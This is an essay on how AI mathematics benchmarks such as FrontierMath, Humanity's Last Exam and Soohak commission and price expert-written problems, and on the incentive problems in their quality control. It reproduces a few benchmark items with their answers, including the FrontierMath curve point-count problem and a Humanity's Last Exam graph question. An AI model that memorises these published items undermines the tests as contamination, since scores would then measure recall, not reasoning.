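# Paying mathematicians to write problems for AI benchmarks: prices, incentives and quality control

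## What an organisation buys when it commissions a problem

A mathematics benchmark is a fixed set of problems with known answers. Researchers give the problems to an AI model, usually a large language model of the kind behind ChatGPT, and report the share it gets right. Some benchmarks reuse problems from old examinations, competitions and textbooks. Others use commissioned problems, which mathematicians write to order, deliver with the answers, and normally keep unpublished. The outside experts who write these problems, paid or unpaid, are called the benchmark's contributors.

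Since 2023, several organisations have offered contributors money. The main benchmarks involved are FrontierMath, run by the research institute Epoch AI; Humanity's Last Exam, a test by the Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI that covers many academic subjects; and Soohak, which a mostly South Korean team built for a government-funded contest between AI developers.

### Why published problems stop being useful

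One reason to pay for new problems, when many old ones are free, is that models learn to solve the old ones. In 2021 researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, released MATH, a set of 12,500 problems from high-school competitions. Skuse recounts in *Why We Are Running Out of Mathematics-Based AI Reasoning Benchmarks* that the best models then scored about 5%, and an average computer science PhD student about 40%. By 2024 OpenAI's o1 model scored 94.8%. At that level the test no longer separates good models from better ones, and researchers call it saturated. Harder problems only delay saturation. In November 2024 *FrontierMath* (Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson, 2024) reported that no model tested could solve more than 2% of the new benchmark. In September 2026 OpenAI's announcement of a new model, *GPT-6 Astra*, reported a score of 98% on Tier 4, the hardest part of FrontierMath.

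The other reason is contamination, the presence of benchmark problems or answers in a model's training data. Developers train models on enormous amounts of public text, which may well include a published problem and its solution. In the simplest case, described by Adamczewski and Bloom in *FrontierMath Erdős*, the model reproduces a solution instead of deriving it, so the score measures memory. Copying questions from public competitions and textbooks is still the most common way to assemble a mathematics benchmark. Son, Kim and colleagues (2026) argue in *Soohak* that this both increases the overlap with training data and speeds up saturation.

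A new problem protects against contamination only while it stays secret. Epoch AI has therefore published just twelve of the 338 problems in FrontierMath, which prevents outsiders from checking the rest.

### From draft to score

One problem in Soohak concerns a three-dimensional space called Σ(3,5,49). Every closed, orientable three-dimensional space fits smoothly inside a four-dimensional one made by joining enough copies of a standard block, S²×S². The task is to find the smallest number of copies that works for Σ(3,5,49). The problem's author thought this number would be hard to infer just by combining published results. Finding it probably takes a strengthened version of a known proof, and to the author's knowledge nobody has published that version.

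Contributors to the main Soohak collection submitted each problem with a complete solution and a line stating the final answer. The organiser later marks every model against this reference answer. Contributors also affirmed that they had written the problem themselves without AI help, and they had instructions not to paste drafts into public chatbots because the drafts might leak.

Next, software applied the model filter, a rule that accepts a problem, or prices it higher, only if named AI models fail to solve it. For Soohak's hard section, the Challenge set, all the large models in the panel had to fail, including DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120B. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) sent a short-answer question to human reviewers only if its panel of leading models could not solve it, and more than 70,000 attempts yielded about 13,000 such questions. *Benchmarks in Leipzig*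 (Stump, Calvo Cortes and colleagues, 2026) describes a set of 100 questions that 49 mathematicians wrote in the spring of 2026. Its filter was more lenient, letting a question through if at most three of five models got it right.

The filter affects the final scores. Phan and colleagues acknowledge that the low scores on their exam were partly by design, since they had tried to remove questions that current models could answer. Whether a model fails also depends on how it is tested. In Leipzig each model made a single attempt, without web search or the ability to run code, and a model that crashed or ran out of time on three reruns counted as wrong. Claude Opus 4.7 solved 13 of the 100 questions under these conditions. When the data company Surge AI later ran the same model 20 times on each question, the model solved 44 at least once.

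After the filter, two members of the Soohak team compared the models' solutions with the contributor's, and wrote to the contributor when a model had produced a coherent argument for a different answer. They corrected 87 submissions this way. They did not have a second mathematician solve every problem from scratch, because an independent solution was too hard to obtain for most of the Challenge set. Only these two reviewers could see a submission until the contributor gave final consent, and they deleted it at once if the contributor withdrew it or they rejected it.

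Soohak's organisers paid only for accepted problems, those that had passed all these checks, at between $36 and $3,623 each. In return they took all rights to the statement, the solution and the source files. The contributor, already under a confidentiality agreement, could no longer republish the material or write variations on it. This can be a bigger concession than it looks when a problem is close to the contributor's own research, and some Challenge authors told Son and colleagues that they had submitted questions of this kind, which they had recently been thinking about.

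To test models on the finished problems, Son and colleagues gave each problem to each model three times, extracted the final answers, and had another model, GPT-5-Mini, judge whether each answer was mathematically equivalent to the reference answer.

When an AI developer can see part of a benchmark, as OpenAI can with FrontierMath, which it funded, the organiser also keeps back a holdout set of problems whose answers the developer does not have. A model that had learned the visible answers should do conspicuously worse on the held-out problems. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* makes this comparison for GPT-5.4 Pro. On Tiers 1–3, the main body of the benchmark, the model solved 52% of the problems with visible answers and 42% of the held-out ones. On Tier 4 it solved 25% of the problems with visible answers and 55% of the held-out ones, but neither tier's difference was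 statistically significant. Tier 4 had only 20 held-out problems at the time, so a test like this would catch wholesale memorisation but could easily miss anything subtler.

### Why the answer is usually a number

The answer to the Σ(3,5,49) problem is a single whole number because proofs cost too much to mark. Soohak and its easier companion set contain 1,042 problems with definite answers. Running eleven models three times on each problem produces more than 34,000 answers, and no organiser could hire mathematicians to read that many proofs. First Proof (2026), a project that does test models on proofs, brought thirty expert reviewers together for two days in October 2026 to grade five AI systems' attempts at ten problems.

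Buyers specify answers that a program can check. Besiroglu and colleagues accept whole numbers, matrices and algebraic expressions that a script can match against the known solution. *Riemann-Bench* (2026), a set of 25 research-level problems, requires a unique closed-form answer and gives no partial credit.

Some questions in this format can be answered by guessing. Natural research questions are often yes-or-no, such as whether a certain object exists, and a model that guesses at random will get half of those right on average. FrontierMath requires the chance of guessing correctly without doing the mathematics to be below 1%. The Leipzig organisers ruled out any answer that a reader might realistically guess in several tries, but they found the rule hard to keep, and several of their questions turned out to have only a handful of possible answers.

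Even when an answer can't be guessed, getting it right is imperfect evidence of reasoning. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) raises this objection to all benchmarks of this kind, including FrontierMath, and cites earlier research in which models often reached correct answers through incorrect reasoning. Phan and colleagues saw the same problem while collecting questions, and encouraged question writers to revise a question when a model had answered it correctly for bad reasons. A program can check a full proof written in Lean, a programming language designed for the purpose, but the organisers of these benchmarks settled for checking only the final answer.

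### What the contributor gets

An organisation that pays contributors a monthly fee for their time bears the risk that their work produces nothing usable. With a per-problem price, as at FrontierMath and Soohak, the contributor bears that risk and earns nothing from a rejected problem. A prize for the best entries adds to the contributor's risk, because a correct and difficult problem can still lose to better ones. Humanity's Last Exam had a prize pool of $500,000, half of it for the top 50 questions and half for the next 500.

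Academics also work for credit. Anyone with an accepted question in Humanity's Last Exam could become a co-author of the paper, and contributors to the main Soohak collection could choose money, authorship or both. The Leipzig contributors received no payment for their questions, although the Max Planck Institute that hosted their workshop covered visitors' travel and accommodation.

For a per-problem price, what matters to the contributor is the expected hourly return:

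expected hourly return = (chance of acceptance × price) ÷ hours spent

If a hypothetical problem advertised at $1,000 takes 20 hours to write and has a 40% chance of acceptance, the expected return is 0.4 × $1,000 ÷ 20, or $20 an hour. In practice, acceptance rates can be low and writing times long. Of the roughly 13,000 questions that reached the reviewers of Humanity's Last Exam, 2,500, or about one in five, made it into the public exam. A Soohak Challenge problem often took a day of work or more.

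If the imaginary contributor spends five more hours adjusting the problem until the models in the filter stop solving it, the chance of acceptance might rise to 60%, which would raise the return to $24 an hour. If the contributor spends those hours rechecking the solution instead, they might find an error that the reviewers would have missed, but the chance of acceptance would stay at 40% and the return would fall to $16 an hour. The price therefore rewards adjusting the problem, even though the buyer would much prefer that the contributor recheck the solution.

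### Paying for what is easy to measure

*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) shows that when an employer can measure only some parts of a job, strong financial incentives for those parts draw effort away from the rest. A factory worker paid per item makes more items, but of lower quality. A teacher whose salary depends on test scores drills the tested skills and neglects students' curiosity and writing.

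In the core of the argument, a worker divides effort between an activity that nobody can measure, t₁, and one that the employer can, t₂. Pay consists of a fixed sum plus a bonus rate, α, times the measured result of t₂. The burden on the worker depends only on the total effort, t₁ + t₂. If α is above zero, only effort on t₂ earns a bonus, so t₁ falls to zero. When the product is worthless without some t₁, the best bonus rate is therefore zero and the employer should pay a fixed wage, even if the worker does not mind risk. The proof assumes that the worker will do a certain amount without any bonus, which seems true of most mathematicians.

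A buyer of problems is in much the same position as that employer. The buyer can find out whether models fail a problem with a few automated queries. Checking the reference answer may take another specialist days, checking originality requires a literature search, and specialists may disagree about whether the problem is mathematically interesting. Paying per problem, and only for problems that models fail, attaches a large bonus to the quality that is easiest to observe. A bad problem can also earn this bonus, since models are marked as failing whenever the reference answer is wrong.

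How much damage this does depends on whether the two kinds of effort compete. Holmstrom and Milgrom show that the case for a bonus gets stronger if work on the measured task makes the unmeasured one easier. This can happen when contributors try to defeat a model, since a problem that needs a new idea tends to be both hard and interesting. The Leipzig guidelines ruled out several methods that make a problem hard without making it interesting: sheer computation, results that nobody could look up, and traps such as a variable named π that a model would mistake for the number.

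The Soohak interviews suggest that pay influenced which problems contributors wrote. Original contest-style problems took a long time to devise and were less likely to qualify as Challenge items, while problems built from research papers seemed a surer way to earn more. Son and colleagues call this an "incentive misalignment", though it is a mild case because they wanted research-level problems anyway. A more serious case is the contributors they banned for submitting AI-generated questions.

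In the theory, an employer has alternatives to a fixed wage. Piece rates can work if the employer monitors quality closely, and the employer can also split the job so that the person who does the measurable part is not responsible for the rest. Expert review is an attempt at both. The Leipzig organisers found a cheaper method, which was to have the author of each question that passed the filter write out a full solution. Neither the models nor the other contributors would see it during the evaluation. In several cases, writing the solution exposed a mistake in the original construction, and the author corrected the answer. These authors were not paid by the problem, so at least some of the errors in commissioned problems must come from the difficulty of the mathematics and not from the price.

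## 2023 to mid-2024: the first price lists for expert-written questions

In 2023, David Rein and colleagues at New York University were building GPQA, a set of multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. They intended the questions to be "Google-proof", so that a clever outsider with a search engine would still get them wrong. A question with a wrong reference answer can look like a very hard one, and the team had to tell the two apart several hundred times. GPQA is a science benchmark, but how the team paid its writers is a useful comparison with the terms Epoch AI offered mathematicians soon afterwards.

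### Bonuses for being right and for being hard

Rein and colleagues sent each question to two other experts in the writer's field and to three skilled non-experts from other fields, who could search the web freely. The writer received a basic fee, plus bonuses when the experts agreed with the writer's answer and the non-experts failed to find it.

Two years earlier, *QuALITY* (2021), a reading-comprehension benchmark that shares two authors with GPQA, combined the two conditions in a similar scheme. It paid writers $12.50 for each passage, plus $1.20 for every question that passed three checks: most validators agreed with the writer's answer, most found the question answerable and unambiguous, and most people who had only a short time with the passage got it wrong. On average, 4.2 questions per passage passed all three, so writers earned an average of $17.54 per passage. The project's cost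 figures imply ten questions per passage, so a little over 40% of questions earned the bonus.

Suppose a QuALITY writer has the answer wrong. Hurried readers will rarely choose it, so the question looks difficult, but careful validators will rarely choose it either, and the writer gets no bonus. A trivial question fails the other way round. Written out:

expected bonus = bonus × chance that validators agree × chance that hurried readers then fail

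If rechecking the solution raises the chance of agreement from 60% to 90%, the expected bonus rises by half. Under a plain model filter, rechecking earns the writer nothing, and it can lose them money if the corrected answer matches the one the models gave. A single bonus has to require both agreement and difficulty, because a separate bonus for difficulty would still pay something for wrong answers.

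Expert agreement with a writer's answer is an imperfect measure of whether that answer is correct. Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark* reports that GPQA's experts were 65% accurate and non-experts 34%, compared with 25% for blind guessing among four options. In about a quarter of the cases where an expert disagreed with the writer, the expert later acknowledged a mistake. A writer could therefore lose a bonus on a good question. This risk is presumably greatest for the hardest questions, which gives writers a reason to ask only about what their colleagues are likely to know.

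A non-expert's failure to answer a question is evidence of difficulty only if the person really tried. GPQA offered its non-experts large bonuses for correct answers, and they spent over half an hour on the average question. *Language agents achieve superhuman synthesis of scientific knowledge* (2024), which compared AI with people at answering questions from research papers, describes more finely graduated bonuses. Its human test-takers earned $3 to $6 for each question they completed. Those who got at least 80% right overall earned the same amount again for each correct answer, while those below 60% got only an extra $1. The project first paid its question writers $50 an hour, then switched to a price for each accepted question, and reported that this always worked out at $50 an hour or more.

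GPQA's experts earned about $100 an hour, according to *Cost-of-Pass* (2025). About three quarters of their time went on checking, since a typical question took roughly half an hour to write and an hour and a half to check. The reference answers have held up fairly well. GPT-6 Astra now matches them on 96.3% of GPQA Diamond, the 198 questions on which the experts agreed most strongly, which would be unlikely if many of those answers were wrong. However, the questions have been public since 2023, so some of that score may come from memorization. Vals AI has archived its *GPQA Diamond* page because it considers the benchmark saturated and no longer runs it on new models.

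A buyer of research-level math problems can't easily copy the method. An expert can't solve a problem in fifteen minutes if it takes specialists hours or days, and nearly every non-expert would fail however good or bad the question was.

### Epoch AI's offer to mathematicians

Epoch AI's undated job advertisement, *Question Writer, Math Benchmark (Contractor)*, probably contains the earliest known terms for FrontierMath authors. It does not name FrontierMath, which Epoch AI announced only in November 2024, but it describes the same kind of problem and mentions a pilot. Epoch AI later disclosed in *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* that Nat Friedman, a technology investor, had funded a pilot of FrontierMath.

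Epoch AI was looking for up to three authors with a PhD-level background in mathematics for a project of four to six months. A full-time author would receive a flat $2,000 a month, plus a bonus for each question that met the criteria, from $300 for the easiest to $1,000 for the most difficult. Epoch AI expected each full-time author to contribute 30 to 100 questions in all and, based on the pilot, to earn about $10,000 a month.

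About $8,000 of that had to come from questions, which means eight a month at the top price of $1,000 or about 27 at the bottom price of $300. In a month of 160 working hours, an author could spend 20 hours on each top-price question or 6 on each bottom-price one. Because the top price is about 3.3 times the bottom price, an author who needs more than 3.3 times as long to write a top-price question will earn more by writing easy questions at the bottom price.

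The expected output is consistent with this. Thirty questions at $1,000 each and a hundred at $300 each both come to $30,000, or nearly four months of bonuses at $8,000 a month.

The break-even point is lower if hard questions fail review more often. With hypothetical acceptance rates of 60% for top-price questions and 90% for bottom-price ones, it falls to (0.6 × 1,000) ÷ (0.9 × 300), or about 2.2. The flat payment protects an author only slightly against rejections. For full-time work, it provides $12.50 of a total of about $62 an hour, so the contract was much closer to a piece rate than to a salary.

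Unlike the later schemes with a model filter, this one did not make pay depend on whether AI models failed. Epoch AI encouraged authors to experiment with AI systems, but the bonus depended on standardised difficulty criteria that authors would see before signing. Elliot Glazer, FrontierMath's lead mathematician, later described how the project rated difficulty, and *LLMs Fight With Both Hands Tied Behind Their Back* summarises his account. Each problem had three ratings:

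- background, the level of mathematical knowledge required, from advanced high school to research;
- creativity, the estimated hours an expert would need to find the key ideas;
- execution, the estimated hours needed to compute the answer once the expert had those ideas.

If the same ratings decided the price, an author could reach a higher band by lengthening a calculation, which is fairly easy, or by adding an idea, for which there is no set method.

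Authors also had to review each other's questions for originality, difficulty and correctness before the questions entered the benchmark, but the bonus counted only the questions they delivered. At the expected rate, an author who spent a working day finding a mistake in a colleague's solution gave up about $400 they could have earned by writing questions. Holmstrom and Milgrom analysed this problem, in which paying for one task draws effort away from another, in this case the quality check. In a group of three, authors also have an incentive to be lenient, since each will soon need the others' approval.

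FrontierMath had grown to involve more than 60 mathematicians by the time it was announced. Most of them must have written only a few problems each, so the full-time author described in the advertisement must have been an exception.

The contract's secrecy rules barred authors from using any platform that might store questions or answers on third-party servers. Epoch AI named Slack, Discord and Google Drive as examples. Commercial chatbots also store what users type on a company's servers, so to follow the rule and still experiment with the models as encouraged, an author would have had to use other problems.

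### Checking an outside estimate of the cost

A commenter on the forum LessWrong, flying buttress, used Epoch AI's job advertisements to estimate the cost of FrontierMath, and arrived at a range of $400,000 to $2 million. The calculation was:

cost = (project lead's pay + problems × price + authors × $2,000 × months) × (1 + overhead)

The project lead's pay was about $100,000, and the number of problems was about 1,000. Both figures trace back to Epoch AI's *Senior Mathematician, AI Benchmarking*, which offered $200,000 a year for seven months to someone who would lead the creation of about 1,000 problems. In that advertisement, however, FrontierMath appears as one of several "separate but related" projects. OpenAI, which funded and owned the core of FrontierMath, had commissioned 300 problems. Putting 300 into the same formula roughly halves the estimate:

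| Assumptions in the estimate | Cost with 1,000 problems | Cost with 300 problems |
|---|---|---|
| Low: $300 a problem, no full-time authors, no overhead | $400,000 | $190,000 |
| Medium: $500 a problem, 10 full-time authors for three months, 30% overhead | $858,000 | $403,000 |
| High: $1,000 a problem, 60 full-time authors for three months, 50% overhead | $2.19 million | $1.14 million |

The high figure is still implausible, because sixty full-time authors would each have written five problems in three months and earned more from the flat payment than from their problems. At the advertised prices, 300 problems would cost between $90,000 and $300,000, and three full-time authors would add at most $36,000 in flat payments over six months. Paying three authors $10,000 a month each for four to six months would cost a similar amount, $120,000 to $180,000. These sums cover only the writing,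 not Epoch AI's staff, outside reviewers or computing, and they are not an estimate of what OpenAI paid.

Under the Senior Mathematician advertisement, the project lead's seven months of pay would come to about $117 a problem if spread over 1,000 problems, more than a third of the lowest price for writing one. Part of the job was to suggest ways of making questions more difficult and to steer authors towards harder or easier ones when the mix drifted from the target, so Epoch AI evidently did not expect the price list to produce the right mix by itself.

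### The first quality rules

One of the sample problems Epoch AI published with FrontierMath is to count the points on the curve x³y + y³z + z³x = 0 over the finite field with 5¹⁸ elements. (A finite field is a number system with finitely many elements. Points that differ only by a scaling factor count as one.) The problem is easy by the benchmark's standards, and it illustrates the purpose of the rules.

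A computer can count the points directly over small fields. With 5, 25 and 125 elements, it finds 6, 26 and 126 points. The obvious guess is that a field with 5ⁿ elements always gives 5ⁿ + 1 points, and the guess is wrong. A theorem of André Weil gives the exact count as

5ⁿ + 1 − (α₁ⁿ + α₂ⁿ + … + α₆ⁿ)

where the six complex numbers α stay the same for every n. The three small counts are enough to determine them: they are the six solutions of α⁶ = −125. Their powers add up to zero for n from 1 to 5, which is why the pattern looks so convincing. For n = 18, each α¹⁸ is (−125)³, or −1,953,125, and the correct answer is 5¹⁸ + 1 + 11,718,750 = 3,814,708,984,376.

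Besiroglu and colleagues published rules that required new, unpublished problems with answers that a program could check. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* documents the current version, in which the model submits a short Python function that must return the answer within 30 seconds.

Question writers aimed for answers that were large numbers or complicated mathematical objects, to keep the chance of a correct guess below 1%. This limit mattered because the best models scored under 2%, so a guessing rate of 1% could have accounted for half of the top score. Reviewers also looked for ways to reach the right answer without the intended mathematics, such as extending a pattern from small cases. Evan Chen (2024), an olympiad coach who had written questions for Epoch AI, recalled in a blog post titled *FrontierMath* that the organisers were "pretty ruthless" about rejecting problems they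 thought a solver could guess in this way.

Contributors did not all apply the rule with the same care. In the comments on *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results*, a 2025 LessWrong post, one contributor wrote that the problems varied greatly in how guessable they were. This contributor had treated resistance to guessing as a critical constraint, but understood that the mathematician Daniel Litt, another contributor, had not fully absorbed it. Glazer's early look at the problems that models had solved also suggests that some were guessable. About 40% of these were in Tier 1, the easiest, 50% in Tier 2 and 10% in Tier 3. In Glazer's view, most of the Tier 3 solutions and many of those in Tier 2 came from "heuristic shortcuts" rather than real understanding. An answer that is safe from blind guessing can still be open to an informed guess, a risk that is much harder for a reviewer to quantify.

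Expert mathematicians reviewed every problem for correctness, ambiguity and difficulty. Besiroglu and colleagues then had a random sample reviewed again and found errors that needed correcting in about 1 in 20 problems. They promised more review and larger bounties for anyone who found an error. The estimate of 1 in 20 was far too low, since an update in June 2026 addressed errors in 42% of the problems.

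Even one of the public samples contained a formula that made no sense as written, and it stayed there for about four months until the LessWrong poster noticed it. The problem's author agreed the formula was wrong and had it fixed, but thought models had basically inferred the intended question from the context.

### Can a problem with a numerical answer be creative?

The same LessWrong post contains the fullest objection to FrontierMath's format. Its author, a former medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), had helped to choose problems for contests with numerical answers. The author concedes that such problems can in principle require a creative idea, but says that ones that do are surprisingly hard to write, and that others who had tried reported the same. The author compares the format to the AIME, an American contest whose answers are whole numbers, and argues that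 someone who has seen enough similar AIME problems nearly always recognises the main idea at once, so the difficulty lies in calculating correctly in about twelve minutes. If mathematicians paid to write problems with numerical answers tend to write problems like these, a high score would be weak evidence of the ability to find proofs, which is the work mathematicians value.

As evidence, the post cites o3-mini, an OpenAI model from early 2025. OpenAI reported that it solved 32% of FrontierMath with a Python tool, yet as far as the author knew, it could not solve a single recent IMO problem. Glazer replied that the model had scored 11% in Epoch AI's own test, and that the public almost certainly had no way to get the higher performance. The post had compared a score from OpenAI's set-up, which allowed much longer reasoning time, with failures of the ordinary version, which weakens its evidence.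 Still, solving 11% of FrontierMath and no recent IMO problems is a strange combination if both test the same skill, especially as about a quarter of FrontierMath's problems were supposed to be at roughly olympiad level.

Chen's blog post, which gives only his own opinion, contains the best defence of the format. An olympiad problem has to suit a person with pencil and paper, so it is limited to elementary methods and short calculations. Its answer, if it has one, is often easy to guess but hard to prove. An AI system has a computer and extensive background knowledge, so FrontierMath could drop those two limits and still demand insight. In Chen's words, "write a proof" becomes "implement an algorithm in code", and the solver has to understand the mathematics well enough to design an algorithm that finishes. Chen admits that this is not a perfect replacement.

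Nobody will get the curve problem's answer, 3,814,708,984,376, by extending the pattern 6, 26, 126, and counting the points one by one is hopeless. But a model can solve it by applying Weil's theorem, a known result, without a new idea or a proof. Chen is therefore right that a correct answer to a problem like this is good evidence of a correct method, though the method may be routine, as the LessWrong author says. The harder problems might be different, but outsiders can't see enough of them to judge.

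The format also affects which mathematics gets into the benchmark. Number theory and combinatorics, where answers are often numbers, made up about 34% of the subject labels in FrontierMath, while the format kept out parts of analysis and geometry. In a discussion that Ivan Eric opened on the Lean community's forum (2024), the mathematician Heather Macbeth pointed out that the benchmark's creators had acknowledged this effect. She suggested collecting problems of similar difficulty for which "the proof is the point".

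The creators had considered translating their problems into Lean, but had not done so. According to Eric, Besiroglu said this was difficult for some problems because Lean did not yet support the relevant mathematics. Joseph Myers, another participant, thought secrecy was also an obstacle. Whoever added the missing mathematics would need confidential access to the problem and expertise in both its field and Lean, and the choice of what to add to Lean's public library might reveal what the problem was about.

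Epoch AI has conceded part of the objection. When it introduced FrontierMath alongside its interviews with four mathematicians about AI, it acknowledged that solving the problems was "not quite the same as constructing original proofs". Epoch AI's *Evaluating Gemini 2.5 Deep Think's math capabilities*, a later test of a Google model, interprets the model's FrontierMath score as a sign of progress in background knowledge and in carrying out complex computations. These correspond to two of Glazer's three ratings, but not to the third, creativity.

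## September 2024 to early 2025: Humanity's Last Exam offers prizes for the best questions

Epoch AI had offered a set sum for each question that met its criteria. The Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, and Scale AI held a contest instead. They announced Humanity's Last Exam on 16 September 2024 in Scale AI's *Submit Your Toughest Questions for Humanity's Last Exam* (2024), and submissions were due by 1 November. Scale AI would pay $5,000 for each of the top 50 questions and $500 for each of the next 500, and anyone with an accepted question could become a co-author of the paper.

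The organisers wanted questions from PhD students, academics and people with five or more years in a technical job. In early trials, undergraduates' questions had tended to be too easy. The organisers' rule of thumb was that the models could probably answer any question that a randomly chosen undergraduate could understand.

### How far the money went

The exam had about 3,000 questions when the organisers released it in January 2025, so the $500,000 prize pool averaged about $167 a question. At least 2,450 of the questions earned no money.

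The number of prizes was fixed, so a good question could win nothing if 550 others were better. Some contributors may have expected a prize for any question that was good enough. Cesare Giulio Ardito, a mathematician at the University of Manchester, heard about the exam on Twitter in late September. His blog post about writing questions for it lists a "definite reward" among the attractions: $5,000 for great questions, $500 for good ones, and co-authorship.

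Hyunwoo Park, one of the most prolific contributors, had 14 questions accepted, many of them in computational game theory, and won $500 in total. That is about $36 per accepted question, well below the $300 Epoch AI had advertised for its easiest questions.

### From 70,000 attempts to 2,500 questions

Contributors submitted each question on the exam's website with the answer, a detailed solution, and their name and institution. Software then put the question to several leading models: GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1, plus o1-mini and o1-preview if the question had no image. A question with a number or short phrase as its answer passed only if every model got it wrong. For multiple-choice questions, one model could be right, to allow for lucky guesses. Phan and colleagues logged more than 70,000 attempts, of which about 13,000, or 19%, passed this filter.

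Marc Roth of Queen Mary University of London wrote one of the accepted questions. The university announced that he and a colleague, Søren Riis, were among the top 50 winners. Roth's question is about graphs, which are sets of points joined by lines called edges. The process starts with one edge, whose ends are labelled 0 and 1. At each step, a coin toss decides which end to keep, and the other end moves to a random neighbour of the one kept. Roth asked for which of five classes of graph every labelled edge becomes equally likely in the long run, wherever the process starts.

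Each move is exactly as likely as its reverse, so if all labelled edges are equally likely at one step, they remain so at the next. The process must also be able to get from any labelled edge to any other. In a graph made of separate pieces, it can't leave the piece it starts in. It also can't reach every labelled edge in a bipartite graph, where the points form two groups and every edge runs between them, because the end labelled 0 can never change groups. So the answer is the class of connected graphs that are not bipartite. One of the wrong options, "all non-bipartite regular graphs", is tempting because it leaves out only the word "connected".

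This question needs an idea but hardly any calculation, and a specialist can check the answer in a few minutes. Another sample question in the paper asks for the number of "natural cotransformations" between two objects built from permutation groups. The question has to define the term, and few mathematicians outside higher category theory could check the answer quickly.

Contributors saw at once whether the models had failed and could reword a question and try again, so a question could pass the filter partly by luck. Suppose that each of six models has a 30% chance of solving a short-answer question on any one try. The question then passes with probability 0.7⁶, or about 12%. If the contributor submits ten slightly different versions and the models' chances stay the same, the probability that at least one passes is 1 − (1 − 0.7⁶)¹⁰, or about 71%. In *sweenesm's Shortform*, sweenesm, who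 submitted two questions on materials science, suggested testing multiple-choice questions by running the models many times with small changes of wording.

Few questions seem to have passed the screening by luck. When the organisers tested the same models again on the finished exam, GPT-4o scored 2.7%, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 4.1% and Gemini 1.5 Pro 4.6%. The scores would have been much higher if many questions had got through that way. Phan and colleagues attribute even these low scores to random variation in the models' answers.

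Human review came next, in two rounds. In the first, each question received one to three reviews, and contributors could revise it in response. The first round left about 6,000 candidates, according to the version of the paper published in *Nature*, *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026). In the second round, the organisers chose the final questions with reviewers who had done well in the first.

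The public set had about 3,000 questions at its release, 2,700 in a revised version soon afterwards, and 2,500 from April 2025. Mathematics is the largest subject, with 41% of the final set, or roughly 1,000 questions, followed by biology and medicine with 11%.

The organisers also kept a private holdout set, and contributors could win prizes for questions in it. Scale AI's leaderboard page reports scores only for the public questions, so outsiders can't compare them with scores on the private set. For the September 2026 version of HLE-Rolling, a regularly updated edition of the exam, the Center for AI Safety replaced some easy public questions with harder ones from the private set. Now that those questions are public, researchers can no longer use them to check whether a model has memorised the exam.

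### Three to five minutes per review

Scale AI recruited the reviewers through its Outlier platform, and all of them had graduate degrees. The instructions for the first round, which Phan and colleagues published in full, asked them to check that a question:

- was at graduate level or above, or at least hard enough to defeat the models;
- asked for something precise, with one objectively correct answer;
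- was original, and not something a web search would turn up;
- was in English and properly formatted.

Reviewers also had to confirm that the models had failed, because the software sometimes marked a correct answer as wrong. They were to give a score of 0 to any question that asked for a proof or an explanation.

The organisers estimated that a review would take three to five minutes. Reviewers were supposed to consider whether the answer made sense as a possible response. It was "okay" if they lacked the background or if solving the question would take more than five minutes. The *Nature* version says the organisers did not expect reviewers to verify the full solution, because so many questions were highly specialised. A reviewer who doubted an answer could mark the question "unsure".

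Reviewers scored questions from 0 to 5 in the first round and from 0 to 6 in the second. The descriptions of the high scores mention difficulty, interest and academic level, but don't require anyone to have confirmed the answer. A reviewer could follow the instructions exactly and give top marks to a question with a wrong reference answer, provided the mistake wasn't obvious.

More thorough checking would have been expensive. Reviewing 13,000 questions one to three times each, at three to five minutes per review, would take between 650 and 3,250 hours. At GPQA's rate of about an hour and a half per question, checking only the 3,000 questions in the January release would take 4,500 hours. At GPQA's pay of about $100 an hour, that would cost $450,000, nearly as much as the whole prize fund. Many of the mathematics questions would surely have needed longer.

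So the organisers could probably have produced a smaller exam with checked answers for similar money. They chose breadth and relied on contributors to get their own solutions right.

### A contest compared with a price list

The table shows how the same $500,000 looks to a contributor at each stage, assuming that all questions at that stage have equal chances.

| Stage | Number | Average prize money | Chance of a prize |
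|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts logged | 70,000 | $7 | 0.8% |
| Questions that passed the model filter | 13,000 | $38 | 4% |
| Candidates after the first review | 6,000 | $83 | 9% |
| Questions released in January 2025 | 3,000 | $167 | 18% |

The first row probably counts some questions several times, because contributors could resubmit them with changes.

At $38 for a question that passed the filter, someone who wrote one in 20 minutes would earn about $115 an hour. Someone who spent 20 hours on a research-level problem would earn less than $2 an hour, unless the extra work greatly improved its chances. That contributor would need a 20% chance of a top prize, about fifty times the average chance for questions that reached review, to expect as much as the $1,000 that Epoch AI advertised for its hardest questions. The contest therefore favoured quick questions from people who already had a suitable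 idea, for example from their own research or from an unpublished exam they had set, both of which the rules allowed.

A contest has two advantages for the organisers. They know the cost in advance, however many people enter, whereas 3,000 questions at Epoch AI's advertised prices would have cost between $900,000 and $3 million. The judges can also reward qualities that are hard to write into a price list, while a fixed price pays the same for every problem that meets the criteria in a difficulty band. Scale AI's announcement allowed the judges to consider a question's quality, or its novelty compared with the other entries.

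The contest's disadvantage for contributors was the added risk of losing to better questions. They could not appeal, because the judges' decisions were final. A fixed price can be more attractive even if it is lower. A recruitment notice on OpenTrain AI, a job site, offers $74 to $127 for each accepted question in a later computer science and engineering project modelled on the exam. That is less than the contest's average of $167, but contributors receive it for every accepted question. The same notice offers $16 to $27 for each completed review.

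It is less clear which system better discourages mistakes. With a price list, a writer whose wrong answer gets past review is paid the full price. In the contest, the writer earned money only if the question also ranked in the top 550. But an error can make an ordinary question look exceptionally hard, and the published scoring rules might not have stopped such a question from winning.

For most contributors the main reward was authorship, which required only one accepted question, while the cash prizes favoured a few outstanding ones. Each further accepted question moved the contributor's name up the author list. A mathematician could therefore polish one problem in the hope of winning $5,000, or write several adequate ones to move up the list. The Center for AI Safety's *Humanity's Last Exam Dataset Collection Site* also has a public table showing how many accepted questions each contributor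 has.

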